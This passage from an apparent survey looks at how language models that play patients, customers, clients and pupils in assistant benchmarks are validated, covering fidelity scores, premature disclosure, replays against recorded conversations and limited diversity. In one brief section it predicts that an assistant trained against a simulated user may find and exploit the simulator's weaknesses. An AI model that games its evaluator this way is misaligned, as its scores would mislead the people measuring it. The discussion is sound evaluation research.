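In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) audited a simulated emergency patient. Its profile comes from hospital records and has labelled fields such as symptoms and history. Three annotators checked all 45 evaluation dialogues against these fields and found that two of the patient's 265 turns (0.75%) contradicted the profile. The annotators' agreement was 0.98 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and remains usable when nearly every verdict is the same.

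This looks better than MultiVerse's result mainly because it is measured per turn. Two bad turns could affect up to two of the 45 dialogues (4.4%), a rate statistically indistinguishable from MultiVerse's three in 100. The figure also covers only contradictions, so, like TeleMedBench's accuracy score, it could miss invented details about things the profile leaves out.

### Awkward questions

LexPilot's probes are questions a reasonable lawyer might ask. None demands everything the client knows, pushes the client to agree with a false suggestion, or asks for the verdict. The closest is a polite, vague question about a legal topic. The client also answered each probe only once, in a fresh copy of the conversation, so the results do not show whether it would give in if an assistant asked three times.

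Audits of ordinary conversations cover only the questions that assistants happened to ask. They fairly test the benchmark as it stands, but assistants are unlikely to manipulate the simulated user unless training rewards it. An assistant trained against a simulated user, as in Cao and colleagues' work with a simulated patient, may find weaknesses that did not appear in audits of models without such training. Checking for this would require new audits during training and probes written to break the refusal rules.

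*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models conduct psychiatric interviews. Its simulated patient uses the stricter two-call design and draws on at most one profile item per reply. For an expert review of the patient, the researchers sampled interviews by only three of their five doctor models. They left out Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B because these models tend to repeat questions, which makes the patient repeat the same denials and could lower its ratings regardless of its quality.

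Excluding the two models is a sensible way to keep the doctors' faults from affecting the patient's ratings. But becoming unconvincing under repetition is also a fault in the patient. The expert ratings do not apply to the two fifths of the benchmark's interviews that the excluded models conducted.

### Checking against the list or against real people

Three clinical psychologists rated 46 DIPSY interviews, two for each of 23 disorders, on scales from 1 to 5. The combined ratings were 4.85 for the realism of the symptom descriptions, 4.65 for the realism of the conversation and 4.72 for fidelity to the profile. On fidelity, one psychologist's average rating was 3.93, while the other two averaged 4.87 and 4.75.

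The psychologist who gave the lower score read the guideline differently. This psychologist counted it as a violation when the patient denied a symptom that the profile did not mention, and the other two did not. The dissenting psychologist had seven to ten years of experience, while each of the others had three or fewer. The combined score of 4.72 does not show this disagreement. Shin and colleagues defend the denials by arguing that every profile contains all the evidence for its disorder. They treat an unlisted symptom as absent, so denying it can rule out other disorders but never the correct one. This is reasonable for profiles that researchers construct from diagnostic criteria, but not for hospital records or court judgments, which may leave out things that were true.

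The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 apply the same criteria to 2,068 interviews. Patients played by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than those played by GPT 5.6 Terra on realism (4.89 against 4.67) but lower on fidelity (4.73 against 4.89). The differences are small, but they again suggest that realism and fidelity can conflict.

LexPilot's experts likewise judged replies by what each question called for, not by what plaintiffs usually say. Their probes covered only the standard client, which answers accurately as soon as the assistant asks. Zhang and colleagues also tried clients that were vague at first, and clients that gave wrong or incomplete information and corrected it a turn later. Claude Opus 5's agreement with the courts fell from 0.518 with the standard client to 0.478 with the vague one and 0.450 with the one that corrected itself. Two other models also did worse, but the three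 models' ranking did not change. Because the researchers scripted both behaviors, the experiment shows that scores depend on how cooperative the client is, but it does not measure how cooperative real clients are.

Experts do not necessarily know how real patients typically talk. Won and colleagues instructed their simulated patient to describe symptoms vaguely, because real patients often do. Three physicians compared its replies with those of the simulator it was adapted from, at the same point in 41 dialogues. They found the vaguer reply more typical of real patients in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. Two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of the dialogues, but three people choosing at random among three options would do so 78% of the time. Their AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.06, against 0.98 for the annotators who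 checked the patient's turns against the profile. One physician, a specialist in digestive diseases, found it hard to say what was typical of patients with breathing or circulatory problems.

Two physicians who read ten complete dialogues found the vagueness plausible, but thought it odd that patients sometimes disclosed symptoms abruptly late in the conversation or volunteered a diagnosis, as in "it seems related to my previous clot problem". Neither behaviour necessarily contradicts a patient's profile, so the check of 265 turns could have passed both. The volunteered diagnoses may even have followed the prompt, which tells patients who speak fluently to name an illness they suspect instead of describing the symptom.

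## Premature disclosure and its effect on the assistant's measured performance

To measure how a simulated user's faults affect the assistant's score, an evaluator can keep the assistant and the tasks the same and change only the model that plays the user. Apart from chance, any difference in the results then comes from the user. Counting the faults does not show this effect.

For UserProxyBench, Jain and Sandhu used GPT-5.5 as the assistant and had seven other models each play the customer once in all 375 tasks (114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking). The assistant's mean reward, roughly the share of tasks it completed, ranged from 0.644 when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer to 0.796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash, a gap of 15.2 percentage points. The gap was nearly 30 points in retail and 28 in airline. It was under five in banking, where the assistant failed more than half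 the tasks whichever model played the customer.

Each task was run only once with each simulated customer, so chance could explain some of the 15.2-point gap between the best and the worst. But if all seven had been equally good, chance would typically have produced a gap of no more than about six points, so most of the gap must come from differences between the simulated customers. The order of those in the middle is less certain.

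### The User Fidelity Score

The reward measures only whether the assistant succeeded. To score the customer separately, Jain and Sandhu checked its behaviour against its own private instructions, which give its persona, its goal, and what it knows and doesn't know. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each task's instructions into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it enforced and concern only the customer. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. The final set has 2,141 criteria, or 5.7 per task, in four families:

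- Premature disclosure: the customer volunteers a detail, gives away the diagnosis of its problem, or recites its instructions.
- Groundedness: it invents information or claims to have done something it hasn't.
- Goal deviation: it stops early, abandons its goal, or accepts an outcome that its instructions forbid.
- Missed information: it withholds something the assistant asked for or skips an action it was asked to take.

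For conversation *i* with criteria c_i1 to c_im, the User Fidelity Score (UFS) is:

f_i = Π_j 1{c_ij passes}

UFS = (1/N) Σ_i f_i

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the customer passes the criterion and 0 if it fails. Because the formula multiplies the indicators, one failure makes f_i zero. UFS is the share of the N conversations in which the customer passed every criterion. If failures were independent, a customer that passed 97% of its criteria would score only about 0.84. A customer that leaks one phone number in a conversation gets the same zero as one that recites its whole brief.

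| Model playing the customer | Assistant's mean reward | UFS | Reward in telecom | UFS in telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.711 |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.895 | 0.254 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 0.737 |
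| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.895 | 0.325 |

An evaluator who picked a simulator by the assistant's reward would prefer Qwen3.6-35B to Gemma-31B, although Qwen broke its rules in far more conversations.

### Why a success score misses early disclosure

In 24.4% of the conversations in which the assistant succeeded, the customer had broken at least one rule. The problem was worst in telecom, where the assistant succeeded and the customer broke a rule in 39.7% of all conversations.

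Premature disclosure was the most common breach, with 480 failures compared with 134 for goal deviation. To estimate the effect of each type of breach, Jain and Sandhu compared the assistant's success rate in conversations with and without it for every pairing of a simulator with a domain. Goal deviation lowered the success rate by 51.5 points on average. Premature disclosure lowered it by only 4.3 points on average, and its median effect was a gain of 3.3 points. The direction of its effect varied across pairings.

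Simulated customers who volunteer details early don't raise GPT-5.5's score, probably because it would have obtained most of those details anyway. A phone company's assistant has to ask for the customer's name and number, so getting them in the first message only saves a step.

Among successful conversations, the assistant made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much. This held for all seven simulators. Tool calls may have dropped more because some customers also revealed the cause of their problem, which would spare the assistant a round of checks. Benchmarks that score efficiency as well as success, such as VagueBench and MAQuE, could therefore give an assistant a higher score because its customer disclosed too much.

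The choice of simulator changed the assistant's average number of turns by 26%. Across the seven simulators, the number of turns correlated with UFS at 0.955 and with reward at only 0.594. Seven points are few for a correlation, but the pattern makes sense, since the assistant needs more turns when the customer waits to be asked for information. This could matter a great deal in training. If an assistant gets the same reward whether or not it gathers the information itself, training is unlikely to teach it to ask. Jain and Sandhu did not train an assistant, so this is a prediction.

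Success rates can show when simulated customers abandon their goals, but not when they disclose too much. In telecom, the assistant succeeded equally often whether Sonnet-4-6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, even though Sonnet followed all its rules in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%.

UFS can also mislead if an evaluator uses it alone. Simulators' scores on the disclosure criteria were almost unrelated to their scores on the others (rank correlation 0.071). Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B falls from fourth to last. An evaluator testing how well an assistant asks questions should look at the disclosure failures first, but one testing whether it can complete a booking might reasonably choose Qwen.

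Jain and Sandhu suggest choosing the cheapest simulator that meets a required score. For a required score of 0.84, that is Gemma-31B, at about 1.75 cents per conversation. Gemini-3.5-Flash scores 1.9 points higher and costs 3.2 times as much. Three of the seven simulators were both more expensive and less faithful than another of the seven.

### Tests in which early disclosure should matter more

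Finding the facts is much of the task in a diagnostic interview. GPT-4o obtained 37.4% of the relevant facts when it questioned the simulated patients in MAQuE, and GPT-5 diagnosed 69.2% of the cases correctly from those interviews. GPT-5 reached 85.2% when given the full profiles, so a patient that recited its whole profile could have raised the result to that level without any improvement in GPT-4o's questions. Gong and colleagues guard against this by limiting each reply to three facts.

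Cooperative simulated users can raise success rates in customer service too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" in which assistants succeed more often than they do with people. Early disclosure is only one part of that cooperativeness, so this does not contradict its small effect in UserProxyBench. Disclosure rules can also change how assistants rank. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, removing the gate information moved companions by up to three places out of 12.

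Scores on some benchmarks depend little on which model plays the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests assistants that use software tools, reports that two scores for an assistant running on GPT-5.5 had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points when the user's model changed. The seven mean rewards in UserProxyBench have a standard deviation of about five points, so the two benchmarks differ less than the 15.2-point gap suggests. *AppWorld-UL* also identifies cases where the assistant wrongly goes ahead without consulting the user, so the user's habits cannot affect the outcome.

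### What changes when the simulator changes

Replacing the model that plays the customer changes the timing of disclosure, and the new model may also phrase requests more clearly, remember more conditions or give up sooner. Jain and Sandhu's comparisons within each simulator remove some of these differences, but a simulator may still disclose more in some kinds of task than in others.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) makes this objection to swapping simulators and to prompting them to be vaguer. It instead alters the simulated user's replies after the model has written them. Software replaces each sentence with "[inaudible]" with a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The model still receives its original sentences, with no indication of which ones the assistant missed, so the simulated user's knowledge and goals stay the same.

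The same method would work in reverse for premature disclosure. Software could add one unrequested fact from the list to some of the simulated user's replies and leave the others unchanged. Any difference in reward or tool calls would then come from that fact, and the evaluator could learn which facts affect them most.

The assistant also affects how well the simulated user performs. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested one simulator with five styles of assistant. When the assistant said only whether an attempt had succeeded or failed, the simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly. When the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, such as which car model it had just tried to book, the simulator in effect had a record to refer to and completed 92.8%. Jain and Sandhu used GPT-5.5 as the only assistant, so a terser assistant might have produced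 different fidelity scores and possibly a different ranking.

### How far to trust the fidelity score

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, so if it misread an instruction in one step, it could repeat the mistake in the other. GPT-5.6-Sol's review reduces this risk for the criteria but not for the grades. The human audit was small, with one of the two researchers reading ten tasks in full and checking 50 further criteria or judgments.

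In telecom, the customer's actions can be checked without a grader because the simulated phone keeps a record of them. In 54 of 658 telecom conversations, the customer failed to make a change that the task required. The grader still passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of the 54. In 20 of them, the customer passed a criterion that directly concerned the missing action. Counting these failures would change the simulators' telecom scores by 0.009 to 0.070 without changing their order. UFS thus seems more reliable for ranking simulators than for measuring how often each one breaks its rules.

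Jain and Sandhu warn that, because UFS measures rule fidelity, a simulated customer with a high score may still underrepresent real users, including people who speak a dialect or have accessibility needs.

### Keeping the customer's agenda outside the model

The workflow experiment suggests that simulators fail partly because they lose track of the conversation. When a method made the simulator track its own history, the standard deviation of its success rate across the five assistant styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0. ARGUS applies a similar idea to customer service by bringing back the agenda used by simulators that predate language models.

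First, GPT-5.1 converts the customer's scenario into a profile and a list of tasks, each with its requirements, facts and conditional preferences. Software places the tasks on a stack, with the first one on top. On each turn, the model can push a new item onto the top, pop a finished one off, modify one when a condition comes true, or wait. It then writes the reply from the updated stack in a separate step. Unlike the writing call in the homeowner example, this step still receives the whole agenda, so only instructions keep the model from mentioning later items.

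Zheng and colleagues sort their twelve criteria into four groups: faithfulness to the scenario, adherence to its rules, progress towards the goal, and format. Besides invented and wrongly confirmed details, the criteria cover missing a condition, misunderstanding the goal, ending too early and slipping into the assistant's role. A customer passes a group only if it avoids every breach in it. The Composite Behavioral Score (CBS) is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates:

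CBS = 4 / (1/S_faith + 1/S_policy + 1/S_goal + 1/S_format)

The harmonic mean drops sharply when one group has a low pass rate. Pass rates of 0.95 in three groups and 0.35 in the fourth give a harmonic mean of 0.665, while 0.80 in all four gives 0.80.

On the retail tasks, with Qwen3-235B playing the customer, CBS rose from 73.1% with the standard single-call simulator to 91.3% with ARGUS. Averaged over models, the rate of "constraint violations" was 21.7% with ARGUS, compared with 39.3% to 46.6% for the five other designs. This category includes premature disclosure, revealing the instructions, and accepting outcomes that the scenario forbids, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement is due to less premature disclosure. The rate of failures to apply conditional preferences differed much less, at 11.7% with ARGUS and 12.6% to 14.7% with the other designs.

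The stack accounts for only part of the improvement. When Zheng and colleagues gave the standard simulator the same structured goals and similar behavioural rules, its retail CBS rose from 65.1% to 78.0% with Qwen3-30B and from 68.1% to 76.1% with Gemma-3-27B. ARGUS reached 85.6% with both. About half of the improvement came from organizing the brief and stating the rules clearly, which also takes much less computation than running two steps per turn.

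### Successes built on broken rules

Zheng and colleagues use the term "illusory success" for a conversation in which the assistant succeeds although the customer broke a rule. Such conversations made up 33.6% of successes with ARGUS and 48.1% to 60.6% with the other designs. These rates are higher than the 24.4% in UserProxyBench, but the customers, criteria and graders all differ, so the comparison means little.

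In one example, a customer wants a guesthouse in the city centre. If there is none, the customer should accept any accommodation there, then ask for expensive places, and only then choose the cheapest of those. The assistant finds no guesthouse and offers two expensive hotels, at £147 and £237. The customer immediately picks the cheaper one. The booking is correct, so the assistant gets full marks, but it never had to handle the customer's preference for expensive places.

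A better simulated customer can raise or lower the assistant's success rate. With Qwen3-235B, ARGUS raised it from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline. These mixed results are plausible because a customer that leaks information or compromises too easily helps the assistant, while one that forgets a request or hangs up early, like those in the τ²-bench audit, makes success impossible. Both kinds of error may be present even when the success rate looks right.

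Training a simulator on successful conversations can also teach it to disclose information prematurely. Zheng and colleagues trained a small standard simulator once on conversations in which the assistant had succeeded and once on individual replies that an evaluator had approved. In retail, training on successful conversations gave a higher success rate (47.0% against 43.8%) but a lower CBS (62.3% against 66.8%). Among the replies that only the first method had kept, the researchers found customers making the task easier by giving information too early.

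One suggestion is to measure assistants only on conversations in which the simulated customer broke no rules. This removes false successes and failures that were the customer's fault. But it also tilts the sample towards easier tasks, where there are fewer rules to break. Even ARGUS had a lower CBS on the hardest quarter of retail tasks (80.2%) than on the easiest (84.9%). Reporting success rates both with and without the flawed conversations would show how much those conversations affect the results.

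The grading in ARGUS has weaknesses. Qwen3-235B was both the assistant and the grader, and in some tests it also played the customer. Five of the researchers labelled 90 conversations to check its grading. Chance-corrected agreement between the grader and the humans was 0.812 overall but 0.603 on constraint violations, the category that covers premature disclosure. Agreement among the humans themselves was poor on conditional preferences, at 0.464. However, a second grader, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ranked the designs in nearly the same order.

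### Knowledge that comes from the model

A fact list controls what the simulated user knows about its case, but the model playing the user also has general knowledge from training. A model playing a patient was trained on medical textbooks, and one playing a homeowner may have learned about the Trees Act. If such knowledge affects the replies, the assistant is questioning a better-informed person than the one described.

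Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether a model can put its knowledge aside when it plays someone who lacks it. They asked models to play people who knew little about a subject and to rate obscure real items from 1 to 7. The items came from six areas, including supplements, household chemicals and brands. Each had a made-up twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. The researchers discarded any twin that one of the tested models claimed to recognise, which removed 697 of 1,158 candidates.

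There is no correct rating, so the measure is the difference between the same persona's two ratings. The persona's general generosity and its impression of the name should affect both ratings about equally, so a gap suggests that the model is using information about the real item. Lee and colleagues collected 145,560 ratings across five commercial models.

In the main condition, the prompt included an explicit statement that the persona had never heard of the item. The personas still rated real items with a favourable record 0.324 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). The gap appeared in all five models and for 72 of the 88 favourable items. It is fairly small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between expert personas' ratings of favourable and unfavourable items.

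An evaluator would not have found these leaks by asking the simulated user what it knew. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues told two of the models that the persona had never heard of an item and then asked whether it knew the item. Neither model claimed to know it in any of 96 answers.

For the 90 items with an unfavourable record, the average gap was close to zero because two opposite results largely cancelled out. When the question asked directly about a documented hazard, such as whether a chemical was safe to use at home, the personas rated real items 0.359 points below their twins. When the question was less direct, such as how likely they were to buy from a company, they rated real items 0.438 points above their twins. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the overall result, so it needs confirmation.

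The experiment cannot fully separate knowledge from wording. Someone who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because "husk" is a real word that suggests a plant. Lee and colleagues did not test people with the same lack of knowledge, so the size of the gap in human ratings is unknown. They suggest the problem could extend to simulated customers, who might become unnaturally cooperative if the model can work out the right solution, but they studied only single ratings and did not test this in conversations.

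### Simulated pupils who know too much

The closest evidence from conversations comes from simulated pupils that teachers use to practise their skills. Each pupil has a profile listing what it understands and which mistakes it should keep making. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 transcripts in which human readers had already found at least one departure from the profile. Knowledge or methods beyond the pupil's level accounted for 36.5% of the departures in an addition exercise, 66.9% in subtraction and 55.4% in science. Because every transcript was already known to contain a departure, these percentages don't measure how often pupils depart from their profiles.

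Five model configurations then received the teacher's messages that had led to such errors, with different amounts of the earlier conversation. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils in these exercises, broke the subtraction profile again in 61.7% of attempts when it saw only the teacher's question. The rate was 90.0% when the prompt contained the earlier conversation, 88.3% when the conversation appeared as a sequence of messages, and 70.0% when the model replayed the whole conversation from the start. Science showed the same pattern at lower rates. Testing a simulated user with isolated questions may therefore miss failures that appear in longer exchanges.

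More capable models generally did better, though the comparison is slightly biased in their favour because every case was a failure by GPT-5.3-chat. More reasoning did not consistently help. In the conditions that included the earlier conversation, GPT-5.5 broke the profile more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

Asking a model to perform worse has little effect even in a simple reading test. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to answer as a typical Norwegian pupil of ten or eleven, who might not always be right. The models answered 95.6% to 98.5% of questions correctly, while real pupils in grades 4 to 6 averaged 68.7%. Balog and Bakken came closer to the pupils' results by restricting the model's input. One step extracts a limited number of statements from the text, and the next answers using only those statements.

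This resembles the two-call design for fact lists. Hiding part of a text or a case record from a model is easy, but the model's general knowledge remains available in both calls. Suppose the assistant asks the homeowner, "Which jurisdiction governs the dispute?" The selecting call matches the legal term to k_3, that both properties are in New South Wales, and returns it. Many real homeowners would ask what the question meant. The simulated user's reply comes straight from the list and answers the question, so it would get full marks for factuality and relevance, although the assistant did not have to explain its question.

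The model's medical knowledge could also influence which facts the selecting call picks. If a simulated patient with a limit of two facts is asked about "any other problems", the model might recognise the illness from the list and choose the two facts that point to it most clearly. A patient without that knowledge might mention a sore knee. An evaluator could test for this by asking the same broad question many times and checking whether the diagnostic facts come up more often than they would if the matching facts were chosen at random.

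## Putting the simulated user in a real client's place

A replay tests a simulated user against a recorded conversation with a real person. The evaluator keeps the interviewer's questions, has the simulated user answer each one, and compares its answers with the person's turn by turn. Probes and fidelity scores instead compare a simulated user's replies with a fact list or with an expert's view of what the question called for.

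Suppose a lawyer had asked the real homeowner in a recorded interview, "Has anyone looked at the trees?" The simulated homeowner, asked the same question, agrees with the real one if both mention the arborist's report or neither does. If only the simulated homeowner mentions it, that is a premature disclosure, and if only the real one did, the simulator has missed a disclosure.

The simulated user and the real client answer the same question at the same point in the same conversation, so any difference between their answers must come from who is answering. Two live interviews can't be compared this way, because an interviewer follows up differently on different answers.

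Because the questions are recorded, the lawyer cannot react to the simulator's answers. If the simulated homeowner says that nobody has looked at the trees, the next recorded question, "What did the report say?", makes no sense. Evaluators can avoid this by putting the real client's answers into the conversation before each new question. Each turn is then a separate test, but the simulator never has to continue from its own mistakes, which it would have to do in a real evaluation.

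A replay also covers only the questions that human interviewers asked, so it cannot show how the simulated user would respond to an assistant that repeats itself or demands everything at once. If the fact list comes from the recording, it leaves out anything the client never disclosed. The test can then catch a simulator that reveals facts too early, but not one that would reveal facts the client withheld throughout. The client could also have answered the same questions differently. To know how much agreement to expect, an evaluator would need a second person to answer them from the same facts.

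### Thirty-three interviews about a salon and a ski resort

To validate the simulated website client in ReqElicitGym, Jin and colleagues replayed recordings from earlier work by Ferrari and colleagues. In one scenario, a hair and nail salon wants software for booking appointments and scheduling staff. In the other, a chain of three ski resorts wants an online platform for bookings and management. At each turn, the simulated client received the conversation so far, the interviewer's latest words, and a label marking whether the question was relevant to a hidden requirement. Jin and colleagues then compared whether the simulated client and the human client each revealed a requirement.

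| Scenario | Interviews | Interviewer's turns | Cohen's kappa | Premature disclosure | Missed disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | 15 | 233 | 0.78 | 6% | 11% |
| Ski resorts | 18 | 322 | 0.69 | 9% | 15% |
| Both | 33 | 555 | 0.73 | 8% | 13% |

The simulated client gave no information in about 92% of the turns in which the person revealed nothing, and it gave information in about 87% of the turns in which the person did. The two error rates, about 8% and 13%, must each be a share of the corresponding group of turns. If they were shares of all 555 turns, the client and the people would have agreed on 79% of turns, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.58.

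The result is good, but the relevance label made the task easier. The main thing a fact-list user has to get right is whether a question calls for a hidden fact, and in the replay annotators had already decided that. In the benchmark, a language model supplies the label. On the same interviews, that model never marked an irrelevant question as relevant, but it missed 9% of the relevant ones, so the benchmark's client probably withholds more than the replay suggests.

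Agreement covered only whether users revealed information, not what the information was. A simulated salon owner who asked for reminders by text message, where the real one had asked for email, would apparently still count as agreeing. The paper is also inconsistent about the standard of comparison. In the text, the comparison is with what real users revealed, but in the table it is with annotators' judgments of what the client should reveal. The two standards could differ whenever a real user dodged a fair question or volunteered a detail.

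Some of the missed disclosures may be volunteered details of this kind. ReqElicitGym's client never offers a requirement unasked, so it would be marked wrong wherever a real person volunteered one. In that case, the 13% would partly measure how far the benchmark's rule departs from human behaviour.

The "real users" may also not have been actual clients. Elsewhere in the paper, Jin and colleagues say that evaluations like Ferrari's depend on people playing stakeholders or on student participants. Someone playing a salon owner has to answer from a brief or make up preferences, which is close to what the simulator does. The replay is good evidence that the simulated client discloses information at about the same points as a person in a role-play, but weaker evidence that it matches actual business owners, who forget things and change their minds.

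### Recorded legal consultations

Law has recordings suitable for a replay. For *LeCoDe*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 235 hours of legal consultations that Chinese lawyers had streamed live and later published as educational videos. The transcribed and corrected dataset has 3,696 dialogues averaging about 30 turns. Annotators with legal training extracted the atomic facts, about nine per dialogue, and scored each from 1 to 3 for its importance to the case.

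The simulated client in LeCoDe answers concisely from its fact list, replies "unknown" when uncertain, and refuses manipulative questions. To choose a model and prompt for this role, Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 consultations, kept the client's first query and five rounds of the real dialogue, and wrote three new clarifying questions for each. They scored each candidate's replies for relevance and factuality. Qwen-max with a first-person prompt that included the dialogue scored highest on both.

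This is about halfway to a replay, since the context is real but the questions are new. The new questions can cover things the lawyer didn't think to ask, which is useful for testing a simulated client that will face many different assistants. But the recordings contain no answers to these questions, so the simulated client's replies cannot be compared with what the real client said.

A full replay with this dataset would also help in interpreting the benchmark's scores. LeCoDe measures recall, the share of key facts that an assistant obtains. As the assistant, Qwen-max obtained 39.8% and GPT-4 obtained 35.9%. The annotators extracted the facts from the original conversations, so the real clients had disclosed all of them. If the simulated client disclosed only 85% when given the lawyer's recorded questions, an assistant that questioned as well as the lawyer would score only 85%, because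 the simulated client left out the rest.

The simulated client may reveal fewer facts per question than a real one. In the recordings, clients spoke about as much as the lawyers or slightly more. The simulated client is concise, so a question that led a real client to mention three facts might get only one from the simulator. The assistants could also ask questions for at most ten rounds, which limited how many facts they could collect from such a client.

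The recordings are a biased sample of legal clients, because the lawyers chose cases they considered representative and published the ones that made good teaching material. People who describe a divorce or an assault to a live audience may also be more open than most clients, or leave out different things than they would in a lawyer's office.

Other legal benchmarks validate their simulated clients without comparing them with real ones. In *LexPilot*, Zhang and colleagues had experts decide what each probe called for. *DLawBench* (2026) gives its simulated clients narrative styles, and annotators who read anonymized excerpts identified the intended style in 96.9% of segments, so a client meant to be withdrawn generally comes across that way. It would take recordings of real withdrawn clients to find out whether they hold back the same things.

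*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a small study that does the reverse, putting people in the simulated user's place. The simulated user can end the conversation once its request has been met. Annotators recruited from a university read logged conversations between the simulator and an assistant. They played the user who had asked the original ambiguous question, and they saw a clear version of that question but not the correct answer. For each conversation, they judged whether they would have stopped where the simulator did.

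This design needs no recordings of real clients, and it tests the decision to give up, which fact-by-fact comparison ignores. If a simulator gives up early, the assistant can't ask its last questions. But annotators read a finished conversation instead of taking part in it, and with nothing at stake, they may be more or less patient than someone who needs the answer.

### Counselling clients

Counselling offers a harder comparison because clients often resist help. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) simulates clients for a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons to change, for example to drink less. The simulator tracks whether the client is ready to change, samples an action such as denying or hesitating, selects a piece of the client's profile if the action needs one, and writes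 the reply. Selecting the information first keeps the client from revealing its whole profile, much as the selecting call does in the two-call design.

Four psychology experts, all co-authors of the paper, rated sessions with six clients. Each client appeared in one original session and three simulated ones, one from the new method and one from each of two simpler prompts. Three experts rated each session from 1 to 5. The behavioural columns below come from a separate analysis of 86 clients the researchers selected from a larger dataset. GPT-4 labelled how receptive each of these clients was and when the client first became motivated to change.

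| Client | Realism, expert rating | Fit with preferred plan, expert rating | Receptivity (1 to 5) | Motivated by turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | 2.38 | 1.56 | 4.12 | 96% |
| Profile and list of actions | 2.50 | 1.56 | 3.86 | 94% |
| New simulator | 3.16 | 2.27 | 3.32 | 69% |
| Original session | 4.72 | 4.61 | 3.27 | 48% |

The original clients outperformed every simulation (p < 0.01). The experts mainly complained that the simpler simulators' clients gave in too easily, and the automatic measurements support this. Even when the researchers assigned a low receptivity to clients simulated with the profile and list of actions, the experts gave them the highest possible receptivity rating.

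The original clients, whom the experts rated 4.72 for realism, were actors. Their sessions come from AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed videos that demonstrate good and bad counselling. The rating suggests that a person can play a client convincingly where a model cannot, but it does not show how either compares with someone in actual treatment.

The simulated clients talked to a counsellor played by GPT-3.5, while the actors talked to a human demonstrating the method. A stilted counsellor can make any client look stilted, and some simulated sessions were short because the counsellor gave up. Replaying the human counsellor's turns to the simulated clients would have removed this difference. The actors also had an advantage when experts rated how well clients fit their profiles, because GPT-4 had written each profile from the actor's session that the experts then rated.

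The new simulator does better on the automatic measures for a similar reason. It chooses its actions partly by how often clients in the same dataset took them, so it should resemble that dataset. Even so, 69% of its clients were motivated by turn 20, compared with 48% of the original clients, who were played by actors, so an AI counsellor would look somewhat more persuasive with the simulated clients.

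### Simulated patients who are too alike

A replay compares one simulated client with one person. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting what a user will ask or say next, reviews several other comparisons, including whether a group of simulated users has the same distribution of behaviour as a group of real ones, for example in dialogue acts and success rates. Comparing groups matters because each simulated client might seem realistic individually while the group lacks the variety that a counsellor or doctor will meet.

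*The Average Patient* (2026) tests this with psychiatric questionnaires. One of them, the PHQ-9, lists nine symptoms of depression, which the respondent rates from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. The researchers gave 17 language models a one-line persona that stated how severe the patient's condition was and had them fill in the questionnaires. For the PHQ-9, the main human comparison was a US health survey with 41,714 adults.

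They compared simulated and real respondents who had the same total, because two people can reach a total in very different ways. A patient who scores 3 on five symptoms and 0 on the other four has a total of 15. So does a patient who scores 2 on six symptoms and 1 on the remaining three. The measure of diversity at a total *t* is the expected distance between two such forms:

D(t) = E[ Σ_k |X_k − X′_k| ]

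X_k and X′_k are the two respondents' scores on item *k*. For the two patients above, with symptoms listed in the same order, the distance is 10. Identical answers would give a distance of 0.

Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of items, while the models did so for 0% to 4.5%. Nearly every simulated patient had nearly every symptom at a middling level. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, where some items are unusual, the models made the opposite mistake, and only 21% of simulated patients reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real respondents with the same totals.

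The researchers explain this with two ideas. One is that a model told only the condition and its severity gives each symptom the level typical for that description. A "moderate" patient who rates everything 2 would get a total of 18, and the median total for that label was in fact 17, above the questionnaire's moderate band of 10 to 14. The other is an information budget:

H(X̂) ≤ I(Π; X̂) + Σ_k H(X̂_k | Π)

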